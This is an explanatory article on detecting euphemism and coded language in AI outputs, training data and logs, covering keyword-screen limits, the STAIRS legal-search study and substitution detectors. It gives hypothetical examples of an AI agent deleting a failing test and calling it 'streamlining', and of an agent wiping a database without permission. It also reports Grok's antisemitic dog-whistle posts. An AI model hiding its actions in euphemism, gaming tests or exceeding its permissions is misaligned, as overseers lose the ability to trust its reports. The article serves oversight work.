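# Detecting Euphemism and Coded Meaning in AI-Generated Text, Training Data and Logs

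## What counts as coded meaning, and where does it appear in AI text and logs?

Coded meaning is meaning that a text's intended reader understands even though the words don't literally state it. People use it to speak gently about death, sell drugs, signal political loyalty, or keep an automatic filter from deleting a post. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text that include such writing, and can reproduce it. Developers and outside reviewers check the models' output, training data and logs for hate speech, help with crimes and signs that a system has misbehaved. If they take every word literally, they will miss some of it.

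Most research on detection covers human writing, especially social media posts. It is relevant to AI text because models were trained on such writing. But a detector that does well on TikTok captions may do worse on a chatbot's answers, and the only way to find out is to test it on those answers.

Detecting coded meaning depends on the philosopher H. P. Grice's distinction between what a speaker says and what the speaker conveys. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work. She means that she is not going, but the words themselves don't mean that. Grice called this unstated meaning "implicature". Blome-Tillmann's *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)* explains that the hearer infers it from the fact that someone made that utterance in that context. If Alan had asked why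 Barb looked tired, the same answer would convey nothing about a party. A reviewer who reads each sentence without what came before it therefore lacks the evidence needed to detect an implicature.

Barb isn't hiding anything. Ordinary conversation is full of implicature, most of it innocent. Concealment is a special case that takes several forms.

### What the writer hides and what the reader needs

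Writers on the subject use half a dozen terms, often loosely. Two questions help distinguish them. The first is whether the writer hides the meaning of a message or its existence. The second is whether a reader needs a rule, a shared convention or an inference from context to recover the meaning.

A euphemism is a milder or vaguer expression used in place of a direct one, such as "passed away" for "died". The writer may want to conceal something or only to be kind. Everyone can see that there is a message, and most speakers know what an established euphemism means. Readers have to work out the meaning of a new one, such as "that kind of content", from context.

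A code word is an ordinary or invented word to which a group has given a second meaning, such as "snow" for cocaine. A reader needs to know the group's convention to understand the word, although context can reveal that it is coded. For example, if someone is selling "snow" outside a nightclub in July, the word probably doesn't have its ordinary meaning.

A dog whistle has one meaning for the general public and another, often hostile, for an in-group. Like a code word, it depends on convention, but it also has a plausible surface meaning, so outsiders have no reason to suspect a second one. If somebody objects, the writer can claim to have intended only the surface meaning.

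Algospeak is wording that people alter or substitute to avoid automated moderation, such as "w33d" for "weed" or "unalive" for "kill". Wording counts as algospeak because of its purpose, whatever the method, so the same expression can also be a euphemism. Human readers often understand it at sight, but the writer hopes that software will not.

A cipher transforms a message by a fixed, reversible rule. In ROT13, for instance, the writer replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the exact message without inside knowledge or context. A cipher hides what a message means but not that it exists, since garbled letters stand out in an English sentence.

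Steganography hides the existence of a message by putting it inside something that looks complete without it. An old and harmless example is a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell a name. To find the message, a reader first needs a reason to look for one, and then a rule for extracting it. Some schemes may leave no visible trace.

These categories overlap at the edges, as dog whistles show. *Blow the Dog Whistle* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies cant, the language that a group uses to exclude or mislead outsiders, and defines it by three elements: both the cant and the word it hides are ordinary natural text, which rules out Morse code; insiders share information that outsiders lack; and the cant should deceive outsiders and escape their notice. Steganography has the same aim as the third element, but it relies on a technical rule instead of a shared convention.

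Xu and colleagues also measured how much the shared information helps. They used records of an online Chinese word game in which two teams of two players each have four secret words. One player writes clues that point to three of the words in a random order, and the partner, who can see the words, tries to recover the order. An opponent who cannot see the words also tries, using only the clues from earlier rounds. The rules forbid clues that depend on a word's position, length or abbreviation, so players have to rely on meaning. On the test items, human insiders matched 88.9% of the clues correctly and human outsiders 43.1%, where random guessing would give 25%. The outsiders beat chance because earlier clues revealed something about the hidden words. A reviewer with an archive of old messages is in roughly the same position, although a party game with a one-minute limit is very different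 from covert messaging.

### The euphemism treadmill

An archive is less useful when the vocabulary changes. The psychologist Steven Pinker called this change the euphemism treadmill in a *New York Times* essay of April 1994 (the quotation collection WIST reproduces the central passage). People invent a polite word for a distasteful thing, the word takes on the thing's unpleasant associations, and they need another. "Water closet" gave way to "toilet", then to "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory". Pinker argued that "concepts, not words, are in charge", so a new name takes on the associations of the concept and does not make the concept more pleasant. Sharon Henderson Taylor had already described a "euphemism cycle" in 1974, according to Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* entry. The linguist John McWhorter, in a passage quoted on the blog Language Hat, considers the turnover inevitable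 and even healthy, because thought changes more slowly than vocabulary and catches up with each new word.

Code words also stop working over time, but because outsiders learn them or filters start to catch them, rather than because their associations sour, as happens with polite words. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) relates the two processes and points out that users can replace an expression once it becomes recognisable, so a moderation detector built around a fixed list struggles with the replacements.

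Some coded terms, however, keep their hidden meaning after they spread widely. *Lexical laundering* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, follows antisemitic slang from the message board 4chan into mainstream feeds. The in-group keeps the original meaning while the word spreads among people who do not know it, and their innocent use helps hide the hostile use. Peter Benzoni, who wrote the study, concludes that this process produces new terms, many of them harmless at first glance, faster than blocklists can catch them.

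### Eleven ways to encode a meaning

If coded words keep changing, it may help to classify the methods of encoding, which change more slowly. Firoozfar and colleagues classified the methods used in what they call indirect linguistic encoding, which is roughly coded meaning confined to sensitive subjects. They sorted expressions only by how the writer hides the meaning in the surface form and how a human reader recovers it, deliberately leaving out the writer's purpose and the topic. Over four rounds, they drew candidate categories from linguistics and cryptography, tried them on 300 posts, added categories for items that did not fit, and stopped when a further 300 posts required no new top-level category. They ended up with eleven mechanisms, divided into 33 finer ones.

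| Mechanism | What the writer does | Mild example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthographic transformation | Changes or masks letters | "dr*g" for "drug" | An eye for the word's shape |
| Phonetic substitution | Writes something that sounds similar | "not see" for "Nazi" | The sound of the phrase |
| Formal compression | Shortens a phrase or word | "DV" for "domestic violence" | A learned abbreviation and some context |
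| Formal encoding systems | Applies a reversible rule | Pig Latin "ex-say" for "sex" | The rule |
| Conventional sign reassignment | Gives an existing sign a new meaning | "420" for cannabis | The group's convention |
| Morpho-lexical encoding | Builds a new word from recognisable parts | "covidiot" from "COVID" and "idiot" | The source words |
| Referential alias encoding | Gives a known person, company or product another label | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | Shared cultural knowledge |
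| Semantic circumlocution | Softens, describes or stays vague | "passed away" for "died" | Inference from context |
| Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | Names something similar or closely associated | "snow" for cocaine | The likeness or association |
| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | Uses emoji or other symbols | "deew" with a left-arrow emoji, for "weed" | The picture's meaning, or here its instruction to read backwards |
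| Cross-linguistic transformation | Switches language or script | "muerte" for "death" | The other language or script |

The last column shows that Grice's account covers only a small part of coded meaning by itself. Firoozfar and colleagues invoke him for semantic circumlocution, where a reader infers the meaning from the utterance and its setting. But a reader can't infer that "420" means cannabis without having learned the convention, and decoding Pig Latin only requires applying a rule. A detection method may therefore handle context well but miss conventions, or the reverse.

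One expression can combine several mechanisms. The number 161 stands for AFA, because A is the first letter of the alphabet and F the sixth, and AFA abbreviates "Anti-Fascist Action", so a reader has to decode both the number and the abbreviation. In 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, two trained annotators marked 1,737 coded expressions, of which 257 (14.8%) used more than one mechanism. Firoozfar and colleagues take this as a sign that new codes can arise by recombining old mechanisms, which a broad classification can describe without adding a category each time. They concede that a wholly new mechanism would require revising the classification, and that their procedure doesn't provide for revisions once it is in use.

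The annotators judged whether an expression was coded before they assigned it to one of the eleven classes of mechanism, so the classes did not determine what counted as coded. They agreed well even on the classes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.789 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In the same study, using the classification to guide language models also improved detection, though the size of the improvement varied by model.

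Identifying the mechanism a writer used to hide a meaning doesn't establish why they hid it or whether it is harmful. A survivor seeking advice on a platform that suppresses posts about violence might write "DV" for domestic violence, and so might someone mocking survivors. Firoozfar and colleagues stress that marginalised people use these methods to discuss sensitive subjects, while harmful users use them to evade moderation. They would have a separate model or a human reviewer assess intent, target and potential harm.

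The classification is narrower than it looks, because Firoozfar and colleagues instructed the language models they tested to apply the label only to hidden meanings that are sensitive, restricted by policy or likely to attract moderation. That restriction suits social media but works less well for the records of an AI system, where a bland phrase for an unauthorised action is a euphemism but may have nothing to do with sex, drugs, violence or anything else that a platform moderates.

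### Outputs, training data and audit logs

Coded meaning can appear in the text an AI system produces, the data its model was trained on, and its audit log. The same phrase can be used for a different purpose in each.

Coded language in training data serves the purpose of whoever wrote the original text, usually a person addressing other people with no thought of a language model. In VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe examined the comments under a single *Daily Mail* TikTok video about a gesture that Elon Musk made at an inauguration event in January 2025. They found emoji, numbers and symbols that refer to neo-Nazi tropes, and commenters who explained to newcomers how to use them. One video, chosen for its enormous audience, cannot show how common the practice is. But comments like these contain the code alongside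 its explanation, and a model that learns from them could plausibly become better at both producing and recognising the code.

The purpose behind coded language is harder to identify in model outputs. A model may repeat a code it has learned even though no user asked for one. It may also use one at a user's request, for example to write a post that will get past a platform's filter, in which case the intent to conceal is the user's.

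An audit log stores a system's prompts, outputs, reasoning, tool calls and messages, so it can contain text from both users and models. Users may write prompts in algospeak to get a request past a safeguard. The model writes the reasoning trace, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer or action, and the reports on what it did. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, is told to repair a program. It deletes a test that the program keeps failing and then records that it "streamlined the test suite". The model may be using this euphemism to hide the deletion, or out of habit, because it was trained on software documentation full of such phrases. A reader cannot tell which from the wording alone, although the log may also contain the command that deleted the test. Messages between agents can also be hard to interpret if the agents develop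 a vocabulary of their own.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, has produced coded language. CBS News reported that on 8 July 2025 Grok commented on a person it had wrongly identified as "Cindy Steinberg" and added: "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." None of those words is a slur, but "every damn time" refers to an antisemitic meme that people use in response to Jewish surnames, as Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checker PolitiFact. The Blue Square Alliance, an advocacy group, classes the phrase as a dog whistle of white supremacists and neo-Nazis.

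When users asked Grok what it had meant, CBS News reports, it called the remark a nod to the "pattern-noticing meme" and claimed that people with surnames like Steinberg, "often Jewish", keep appearing in extreme left-wing activism. The meaning of a dog whistle is often disputed, but this one is not, because Grok explained it. Other posts openly praised Hitler by name. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) states that Grok repeated, more than 100 times within an hour, a trope that neo-Nazis commonly use to dehumanise Jews.

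Grok's own explanation of the phrase does not establish why Grok produced it, because that explanation is also generated text. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) connects the posts with a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a chatbot's replies. Under the new instructions, Grok was not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised, because the models behind chatbots are first trained on unfiltered online data.

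xAI's explanation puts more weight on the surrounding conversation. In the statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, the company blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had brought back obsolete instructions. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and xAI found that this led Grok to reinforce hateful leanings already present in a thread. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI was describing its own failure on the strength of its own experiments, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the explanations are compatible: the training data could supply the phrase, and the instructions and the thread could bring it out. Neither requires any plan on Grok's part to slip a message past anyone.

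### Precision, recall and F1

Developers of a detector for coded meaning have to count both false alarms and misses. If four of ten posts are coded and the detector flags five posts, including three of the coded ones, it has raised two false alarms and missed one coded post.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly coded, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of all truly coded items that the detector flags, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

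F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector needs both good precision and good recall to get a high F1. If it flagged all ten posts, its recall would be 1.00 and its precision 0.40. Its F1 would be about 0.57, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.70. Plain accuracy, the share of all items labeled correctly, can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that flags nothing labels six of the ten posts correctly but finds no coded meaning.

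Many studies report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the coded and harmless classes. In the original example, the detector left five posts unflagged, including four of the six harmless ones. The harmless class therefore has a precision of 0.80, a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.73. Averaging that F1 with the coded class's F1 of 0.67 gives a macro-F1 of 0.70. A macro-F1 is therefore not directly comparable with an F1 for the coded class alone, even when both describe the same detector on the same posts.

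F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which often doesn't suit the task. Firoozfar and colleagues argue that a detector that favours recall can make sense for a first screening, because later reviewers never see the coded posts it misses. They reject the same detector for automatic moderation, where each false alarm would penalise someone who had written nothing coded.

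## Why do keyword lists miss euphemism, and how much do they miss?

The cheapest first screening is a keyword screen, which flags any text containing a listed word, phrase or character pattern. It runs quickly on millions of texts, and a reviewer can always see what triggered it. But a euphemism replaces the direct word, which is the word most likely to be on the list. The best-known measurement of what keyword searches miss comes from a lawsuit in the late 1970s. Experienced staff found about a fifth of the documents they needed but believed they had found more than three-quarters.

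### How a keyword screen works

A program that compares characters treats "Weed", "weed" and "w33d" as three different strings. A screen therefore first normalises the text, converting variants to a single form. It changes capitals to lower case, replaces accented or decorative letters with plain ones, removes stray punctuation from inside words, and turns common substitutes back into letters, so that "w33d" becomes "weed". This undoes much respelling, but it can also destroy a code. For example, a rule that changes 4 to "a", 2 to "z" and 0 to "o" turns the cannabis code "420" into "azo", so a careful developer keeps the original text and searches both versions.

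Developers can also undo a cipher at this stage if they know its rule. ROT13 always turns "weed" into "jrrq", so they can decode a copy of every text and search that, or add "jrrq" to the list. Pig Latin is no harder to undo. Normalising doesn't help if they don't know the rule or the cipher needs a secret key.

Next, the screen compares the text with the list, using its developers' definition of a match. Matching a term anywhere in the text means that "ass" will flag "grass" and "assessment", while matching only whole words means that "drug" will miss "drugs". A common compromise is truncation, which cuts a term to its stem. Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, gives the example of "analy", which covers "analyst", "analysis" and "analyzer". Patterns can also leave room for a masked letter, as in "dr*g", or require two words to occur in the same sentence.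 *NIST Interagency Report 4873*, a tutorial on indexing single words, warns that poor choices of this kind produce systems that most users would consider failures.

Finally, the developers can add synonyms and related terms from a thesaurus to the list. The list will then include established euphemisms such as "passed away", but it won't include "unalive" until somebody adds that word to the thesaurus. A thesaurus also can't supply a phrase that five colleagues coined last week for something only they know about.

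A screen can reverse two of the eleven mechanisms in Firoozfar and colleagues' classification by rule, respelling and known ciphers, and perhaps some sound-alikes with a pronunciation dictionary. Abbreviations, aliases, blended words, emoji, foreign words and signs with a new meaning follow no such rule, so somebody has to list each one. Circumlocution mostly can't be listed. Metaphors such as "snow" can be, but the screen will then also flag ordinary uses of the word.

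### Three kinds of miss

A keyword screen sometimes misses a text because nobody listed the term. *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) reports that humans do "exceedingly poorly" at choosing keywords, although most researchers seem to find it easy because they search the web every day. Adding the term once somebody comes across it fixes this kind of miss, until writers switch to a new term.

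Other terms are ordinary words used in a second sense, so knowing the term isn't enough. A list that includes "snow" will flag weather reports along with offers of cocaine. Blair (1986) makes the general point in *Full Text Retrieval* that searchers can fairly easily predict words that occur in the documents they want, but they need words that also don't occur in the documents they don't want.

And in some texts no single word carries the meaning, as in Barb's reply that she has to work.

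An invented example contains all three. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's servers has wiped a customer database without permission, and a reviewer wants to find every report about it.

| No. | Report | About the wiped database? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The accident on Tuesday wiped the customer database. | Yes |
| 2 | The event on Tuesday affected some customer records. | Yes |
| 3 | The situation with the customer records is under control. | Yes |
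| 4 | We solved Tuesday's problem by restoring a backup. | Yes |
| 5 | The agent went rather further than we had asked. | Yes |
| 6 | The calendar now shows the event on Friday. | No |
| 7 | Every mouse click creates an event in the log. | No |
| 8 | A customer had a problem with a long password. | No |
| 9 | The nightly check found no problem. | No |
| 10 | The agent helped a student with a maths problem. | No |
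| 11 | The staffing situation should improve next week. | No |
| 12 | In this situation the agent asks for approval. | No |

A list containing just the word "accident" flags only report 1, giving 100% precision and 20% recall. If the reviewer adds "event", "situation" and "problem", the list flags every report except report 5. Recall rises to 80%, but only 4 of the 11 flagged reports are about the database, so precision falls to 36%.

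That trade is fair with twelve reports, but a real archive holds far more ordinary text. With 700 reports like numbers 6 to 12 instead of seven, the longer list would flag 704 reports, only four of them about the database, for a precision of 0.6%. The reviewer could try to raise precision by also requiring the word "customer". In the small set, this leaves reports 1, 2, 3 and 8, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. In the large set, it leaves 103 reports, only three of them about the database. In both sets, the search misses report 4 again. Report 5 never appears in any of the results, because every word in it is too common to list.

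### Blair and Maron's test

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured these losses on a real archive. They tested STAIRS, an IBM text-search system that a corporation was using to defend itself in a large lawsuit. A confidentiality agreement kept them from naming the case. Bauman (1994), in *Text retrieval*, which draws on an interview with Blair, identifies it as the litigation over BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's railway system. One of BART's automatic trains had run through the station at the end of the line in Fremont and into the car park.

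The database covered just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Searchers could combine words with "and", "or" and "not", and could require them to appear next to each other or in the same sentence or paragraph.

The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the system turned each request into searches and sent the lawyer copies of what they found. The lawyer rated every document "vital", "satisfactory", "marginally relevant" or "irrelevant", and could ask for more searching as often as necessary. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it was satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then measured precision and recall for 40 of the requests, and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias in the ratings.

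The researchers could calculate precision directly from the ratings, but for recall they also had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains that a random sample of the whole database was no use because most requests had only about 100 to 200 relevant documents among the 40,000. A random sample of a thousand documents would contain about two to five of them. When the researchers drew a random sample as a control, they found no relevant documents.

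So the researchers sampled from the parts of the database where missed documents were most likely to be. Suppose the paralegals had searched for documents containing "Fremont", "accident" and "train". The researchers could then look at documents with "Fremont" and "train" but not "accident", documents with "accident" and "train" but not "Fremont", and so on. Three words give six such groups, and *n* words give 2ⁿ − 2, because the paralegals had already searched the group with every word and the researchers left out the group with none. The researchers widened the groups with synonyms, drew random samples from them, and gave the samples to the lawyers, who rated them without knowing that they weren't results of their own searches.

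Recall figures obtained in this way are upper limits, because they leave out any relevant documents outside the sampled groups. If a search found 30 relevant documents and missed an estimated 120 more, based on the samples, recall would be 30 ÷ 150, or 20%. But if another 50 relevant documents lay outside the sampled groups, recall would really be 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Blair and Maron thought they might not have found even half of the missed documents. This gap is serious for coded meaning, because a text containing none of the search words or their synonyms lies outside every group.

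Average recall was 20% and average precision was 79%. Blair's 1986 article gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.9 percentage points for recall. Only one of the 40 searches exceeded 75% recall, the level the lawyers believed they had reached in all of them. The worst search found 2.8% of the relevant documents.

The searches did better on "vital" documents, with an average recall of 48.2%, but the lawyers had wanted all of them. That average leaves out 13 requests for which neither the results nor the samples contained a vital document. Blair calculates that the average would drop to 32.6% if each of those requests had a vital document that was missed.

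### Why good results misled the lawyers

Someone who reads search results can judge their precision but not their recall. About four in five of the documents returned were relevant, so the searches looked good. In nine of the 40 searches, every document returned was relevant, yet recall stayed below 19% in all nine. Blair connects this with the "fallacy of abundance", the information scientist Don Swanson's 1960 term for the illusion that little remains hidden when a search turns up plenty of material.

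Blair checked whether the lawyers had simply confused the two measures and found that the evidence didn't support this. On several requests they asked for more searching even though the first results had a precision above 75%, and on others they said they were satisfied after precision had fallen sharply. The searches they accepted straight away had an average precision of 85%, which is not significantly higher than the overall figure.

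Blair and Maron explain this by the difference between recognising and remembering. The lawyers could tell whether a document mattered when they saw it, and their ratings barely changed when the researchers gave them the same documents again without telling them. But nobody could remember all 350,000 pages, so nobody noticed what was missing.

The paralegals were not to blame for the missed documents either. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches at the terminal, average recall was 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance with so few searches. The researchers eventually found many of the missed documents by using other search words, but this doesn't show that the method works well in skilled hands. They had more than 40 years of experience between them, and some requests still took them over 40 hours at the terminal. They compared relying on such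 searches to buying a combination lock from a company that leaves the customer to discover the combination.

### What the missed documents called the accident

In one request, the lawyers asked for every document that discussed the accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with several proper names. Some of the documents they missed used "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty" instead, often without any of the names. Others referred to the accident only as the subject of an earlier letter. The minutes of one meeting began with a speaker saying that everyone knew why they were there.

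People who were angry about the event called it an accident, while those who had been involved, and might be to blame, tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The search therefore found the accusations more easily than the accused people's own accounts, which an investigator would particularly want to read.

But most of Blair and Maron's examples aren't euphemisms. In one search, three key terms found some of the relevant documents, and the researchers later discovered 26 more words and phrases that found others. In another, they added 44 terms to the original four. When they searched for "trap correction", they found that some documents called it "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and the reports from a city where engineers had tested it called it the "air truck". The researchers gave up after more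 than 40 hours, with no reason to think they had found every name.

Spelling mistakes such as "guage" and "correspondance" also hid documents, but a screen with good pattern matching would recover those. Slang hid others, because few lawyers would think to search for "fried" to find a burned-out circuit, or "sick" or "dead" to find a broken mechanism. But some slang would have helped. People sometimes called a critical and embarrassing issue the "smoking gun", which would have been an excellent search term.

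Blair told Bauman that the company had paid an engineer to spend a year and a half building a thesaurus for the database, and that it led to no relevant documents that other searches couldn't find. The engineer had linked "girders", "beams", "braces" and "frames" with one another, but not with "steel quantity", the phrase the lawyers used, because engineers don't talk that way. This is Blair's recollection many years later, not a published measurement, but it fits the general problem that a thesaurus reflects the vocabulary of the person who compiles it.

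Blair and Maron didn't count the misses by cause, so the whole 80% miss rate can't be attributed to euphemism. The database also generally held only selected portions of each document, about 100,000 pages in all, while the lawyers judged the originals on paper. The 1985 paper hardly mentions this, but Blair reported it in an article the following year. Some searches may have failed because the right word was on a page that nobody had entered.

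Adding all the vague words to the search would have returned too many documents, as in the invented example but on a larger scale. Many single words matched more than 10,000 documents, a problem that Blair and Maron call output overload. The searchers therefore required several words at once, sometimes four or five, but each added word also excluded relevant documents.

Blair and Maron illustrate the effect with made-up probabilities. If a searcher thinks of a word with probability 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7, the chance of finding that document with the word is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. For a second word, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the chance is 30%. If the search requires both words, the chance falls to 0.42 × 0.30 = 12.6%. With five required words and every probability set to 0.7, it is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3%.

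This is too pessimistic as a forecast. It treats the words as independent, but a report that mentions Fremont is more likely than most to mention a train. It also describes a single search, whereas the paralegals pooled the results of many. Still, requiring another word can never add a document to the results and will usually remove some.

### Salton's objections and the reply

Gerard Salton, who had published some of the early favourable results on automatic text search, disputed Blair and Maron's conclusions in 1986, but not their figures. He argued that their weighted averages, 20% recall and about 75% precision, were typical of working systems and rather good. He mainly compared STAIRS with Medlars, a medical literature service with over 700,000 documents that experts had indexed by hand. High-precision searches of Medlars had 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as STAIRS. With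 broader searches, recall rose to 89% and precision fell to 20%, and users had to look through only 500 to 600 documents. On this view, lawyers who wanted high recall could have searched more broadly and accepted more irrelevant documents.

Salton also objected that Blair and Maron had recommended manual indexing without testing it. In a NASA trial with 44,000 documents, searching titles and abstracts had a recall of 78%, compared with 56% for searching index terms assigned by human experts.

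Salton was right that the STAIRS study included no such comparison, but his examples are less reassuring for euphemism. Scientists put the subject of a paper in its title and abstract because they want people to find it. Salton also thought that Medlars avoided output overload mainly because its varied collection, which covered all of biomedicine, made irrelevant material easy to exclude, whereas the lawsuit documents in the STAIRS study all related to the same dispute.

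Blair and Maron (1990), in *Full-text information retrieval*, answered Salton point by point. Blair's 1986 and 1996 articles give another reason to doubt the Medlars comparison. Any estimate of recall depends on how hard the evaluators look for missed documents, so those who barely look will report high recall. Swanson had argued that the Medlars estimate was biased for reasons like this, and that Cranfield II, another classic evaluation, might have overlooked about 90% of the relevant documents. If he was right, the 19% for Medlars and the 20% for STAIRS aren't comparable, and the 89% is probably too high.

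Blair was defending his own study. He also reported that internal tests at the legal publisher Westlaw and a study of case-law searches had confirmed it, but he learned of the Westlaw results only privately.

Other search methods of the time did not clearly do better than keyword lists. Tomlinson (2008) compared several on the 2007 Legal Track of TREC, a series of public tests of search systems. The baseline was a set of keyword queries that the two sides of a dispute had negotiated. He tried looser versions of these queries, ranked searches based on their keywords or on the plain-language request, and a combination of methods. None had a higher average estimated recall than the negotiated queries at the cut-off he used. This supports letting an opponent help write the list, but it doesn't show that the list found most of the relevant documents.

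### From legal files to AI logs

The 20% figure does not predict results for AI logs. Bauman points out that it isn't a fixed limit even for legal files, because poor organisation would have hampered any search in the BART case. The complaint had 13 issues, and the company merged the documents on all of them into one collection with no field to tell them apart. Blair said searchers could have tolerated much more ambiguity in a smaller set about the Fremont accident alone. A reviewer of AI logs can likewise first narrow the search to one agent and the hours around a suspected incident, where a word like "situation" might bring up ten entries instead of ten thousand. Blocklists can also reach high recall on technical subjects whose terms have few everyday substitutes.

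The reasons for the misses do apply to logs. Different authors will use different names for the same incident, and vague names such as "event" and "problem" are, if anything, more common in software records than in letters. A reviewer who sees only flagged entries will also have as much trouble noticing what is missing as the lawyers did. A study of human correspondence can't show whether an AI agent describes its own errors as mildly as the engineers described theirs.

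Unlike some AI text, the legal documents were not written to evade a keyword search. The people who wrote of an "unfortunate situation" may have wanted to protect themselves, but they were writing to colleagues. Users who write prompts in algospeak are trying to evade a keyword screen, so a screen might well find a smaller share of what they hide.

Other differences could make the search easier. The BART files came from many people in different companies and professions, but one model may keep using the same few phrases. A reviewer who finds one euphemism can then search for other places where it appears. If the log includes commands, the reviewer can also search for the command that deletes a database. This will find the deletion whatever the agent's report calls it, but it will also find every authorised deletion.

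## How can software find code words that nobody has listed?

A keyword screen can't catch a new code word until somebody learns about it. Software can help find it, because the surrounding words often reveal it. If "snow" keeps appearing next to prices and weights, a program can detect the pattern. A dictionary won't supply the second meaning. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) points out that the hidden senses of code words are missing from the public vocabulary. In a study of ordinary words with nonstandard uses on Twitter, Aoki, Sasano and colleagues (2019) instead measured how badly a word's expected meaning fits its context.

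A reader can notice that a word doesn't fit its context without knowing its hidden meaning. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forum post complaining that the "ice" on sale is less pure than its vendors claim. People buying frozen water don't usually worry about its purity, so a reader can tell that "ice" means something else before learning that it means methamphetamine.

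### Words that don't fit their sentence

The simplest approach is to look for a word that doesn't fit the rest of its sentence. *Detecting Word Substitutions in Text* (Fong, Roussinov and Skillicorn, 2008) considers writers who expect their messages to be checked against a watchlist. They replace a suspicious word with a harmless one that is about equally common, so that its frequency doesn't reveal the change. In the paper's example, "attack" becomes "campaign", giving "we expect that the campaign will happen tonight".

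They estimated how well a word fits by counting web pages with the search engine Yahoo. Their first measure is sentence oddity:

sentence oddity = pages containing all the other words ÷ pages containing all the words

Removing a word from a search should raise the number of matching pages much more if the word doesn't belong in the sentence. A Yahoo search found 5.78 million pages with the other words of the example, 2.42 million when "attack" was included and 1.63 million when "campaign" was included. Dividing the first count by each of the others gives an oddity of 2.4 for the original sentence, which has "attack", and 3.5 for the altered one, which has "campaign". An enhanced version of the measure excludes pages with the suspected word from the numerator.

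Other measures count exact phrases. "Attack will happen" appeared on 9,260 pages and "campaign will happen" on only 132. Pointwise mutual information also takes into account how common the parts of a phrase are:

PMI = pages with the word × pages with the neighbouring phrase ÷ pages with the two together

This reverses the usual definition, so a high value means the combination is unusual. The value for "campaign" with "will happen" is about 67 times the value for "attack" with the same phrase.

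The last group of measures replaces the suspected word with a more general term, or hypernym, and subtracts the old page count from the new one. The count will probably fall if the original word fits the sentence, as when "feline" replaces "cat", but may rise if it doesn't. Replacing "attack" with "operation" lowered the count by 1.11 million pages, while replacing "campaign" with "race" raised it by 340,000.

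Each measure is weak by itself. Training on labelled sentences put the cut-off for sentence oddity at 4.6, so that measure would miss the altered sentence. The count for the phrase to the left of the word would wrongly flag the original sentence as well, because its cut-off is 155 pages and "expect that the attack" appeared on only 50.

But the measures tend to fail on different sentences, so Fong and colleagues combined them in a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. They took 1,714 sentences from the emails of the energy company Enron and 566 from the Brown corpus, a collection of more formal writing from 1961, and added an altered copy of each. They trained the tree on three-quarters of the sentences and tested it on the rest. It detected 95% of the altered Enron sentences and wrongly flagged 11% of the originals. Sentence oddity alone had detected 51% of the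 altered Enron sentences, with 21% false positives. On the Brown sentences, the tree detected 84% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 16% of the originals.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers altered the sentences. They replaced the first noun with the next one on a frequency list, which turned "an agent will assist you" into "an vote will assist you". People who choose a code word usually pick one that fits the sentence better. Fong and colleagues mention that al Qaeda for a time used "wedding" for "attack", and a wedding, like an attack, has a place, a time and participants who must arrive together. A detection rate of about 90% for such swaps doesn't show how often the method would catch a well-chosen code word. The test also covered only the first noun, while software that screens real text would have to check every noun and risk a false alarm each time.

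Half of the test sentences were altered, but real messages would contain far fewer substitutions. Fong and colleagues calculate that if one sentence in a million has a substitution, a 10% false-positive rate will flag 100,000 innocent sentences for each coded one. They suggest flagging a message only if at least three of its sentences look altered, and they estimate that this would wrongly flag about 1.2% of ten-sentence messages. That estimate seems too low. If errors occur independently in 10% of sentences, about 7% of innocent ten-sentence messages will have at least three errors, and about 1.3% will have at least four. Even a threshold of three would miss about four in five messages that contain just one coded sentence.

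### Words with different neighbours

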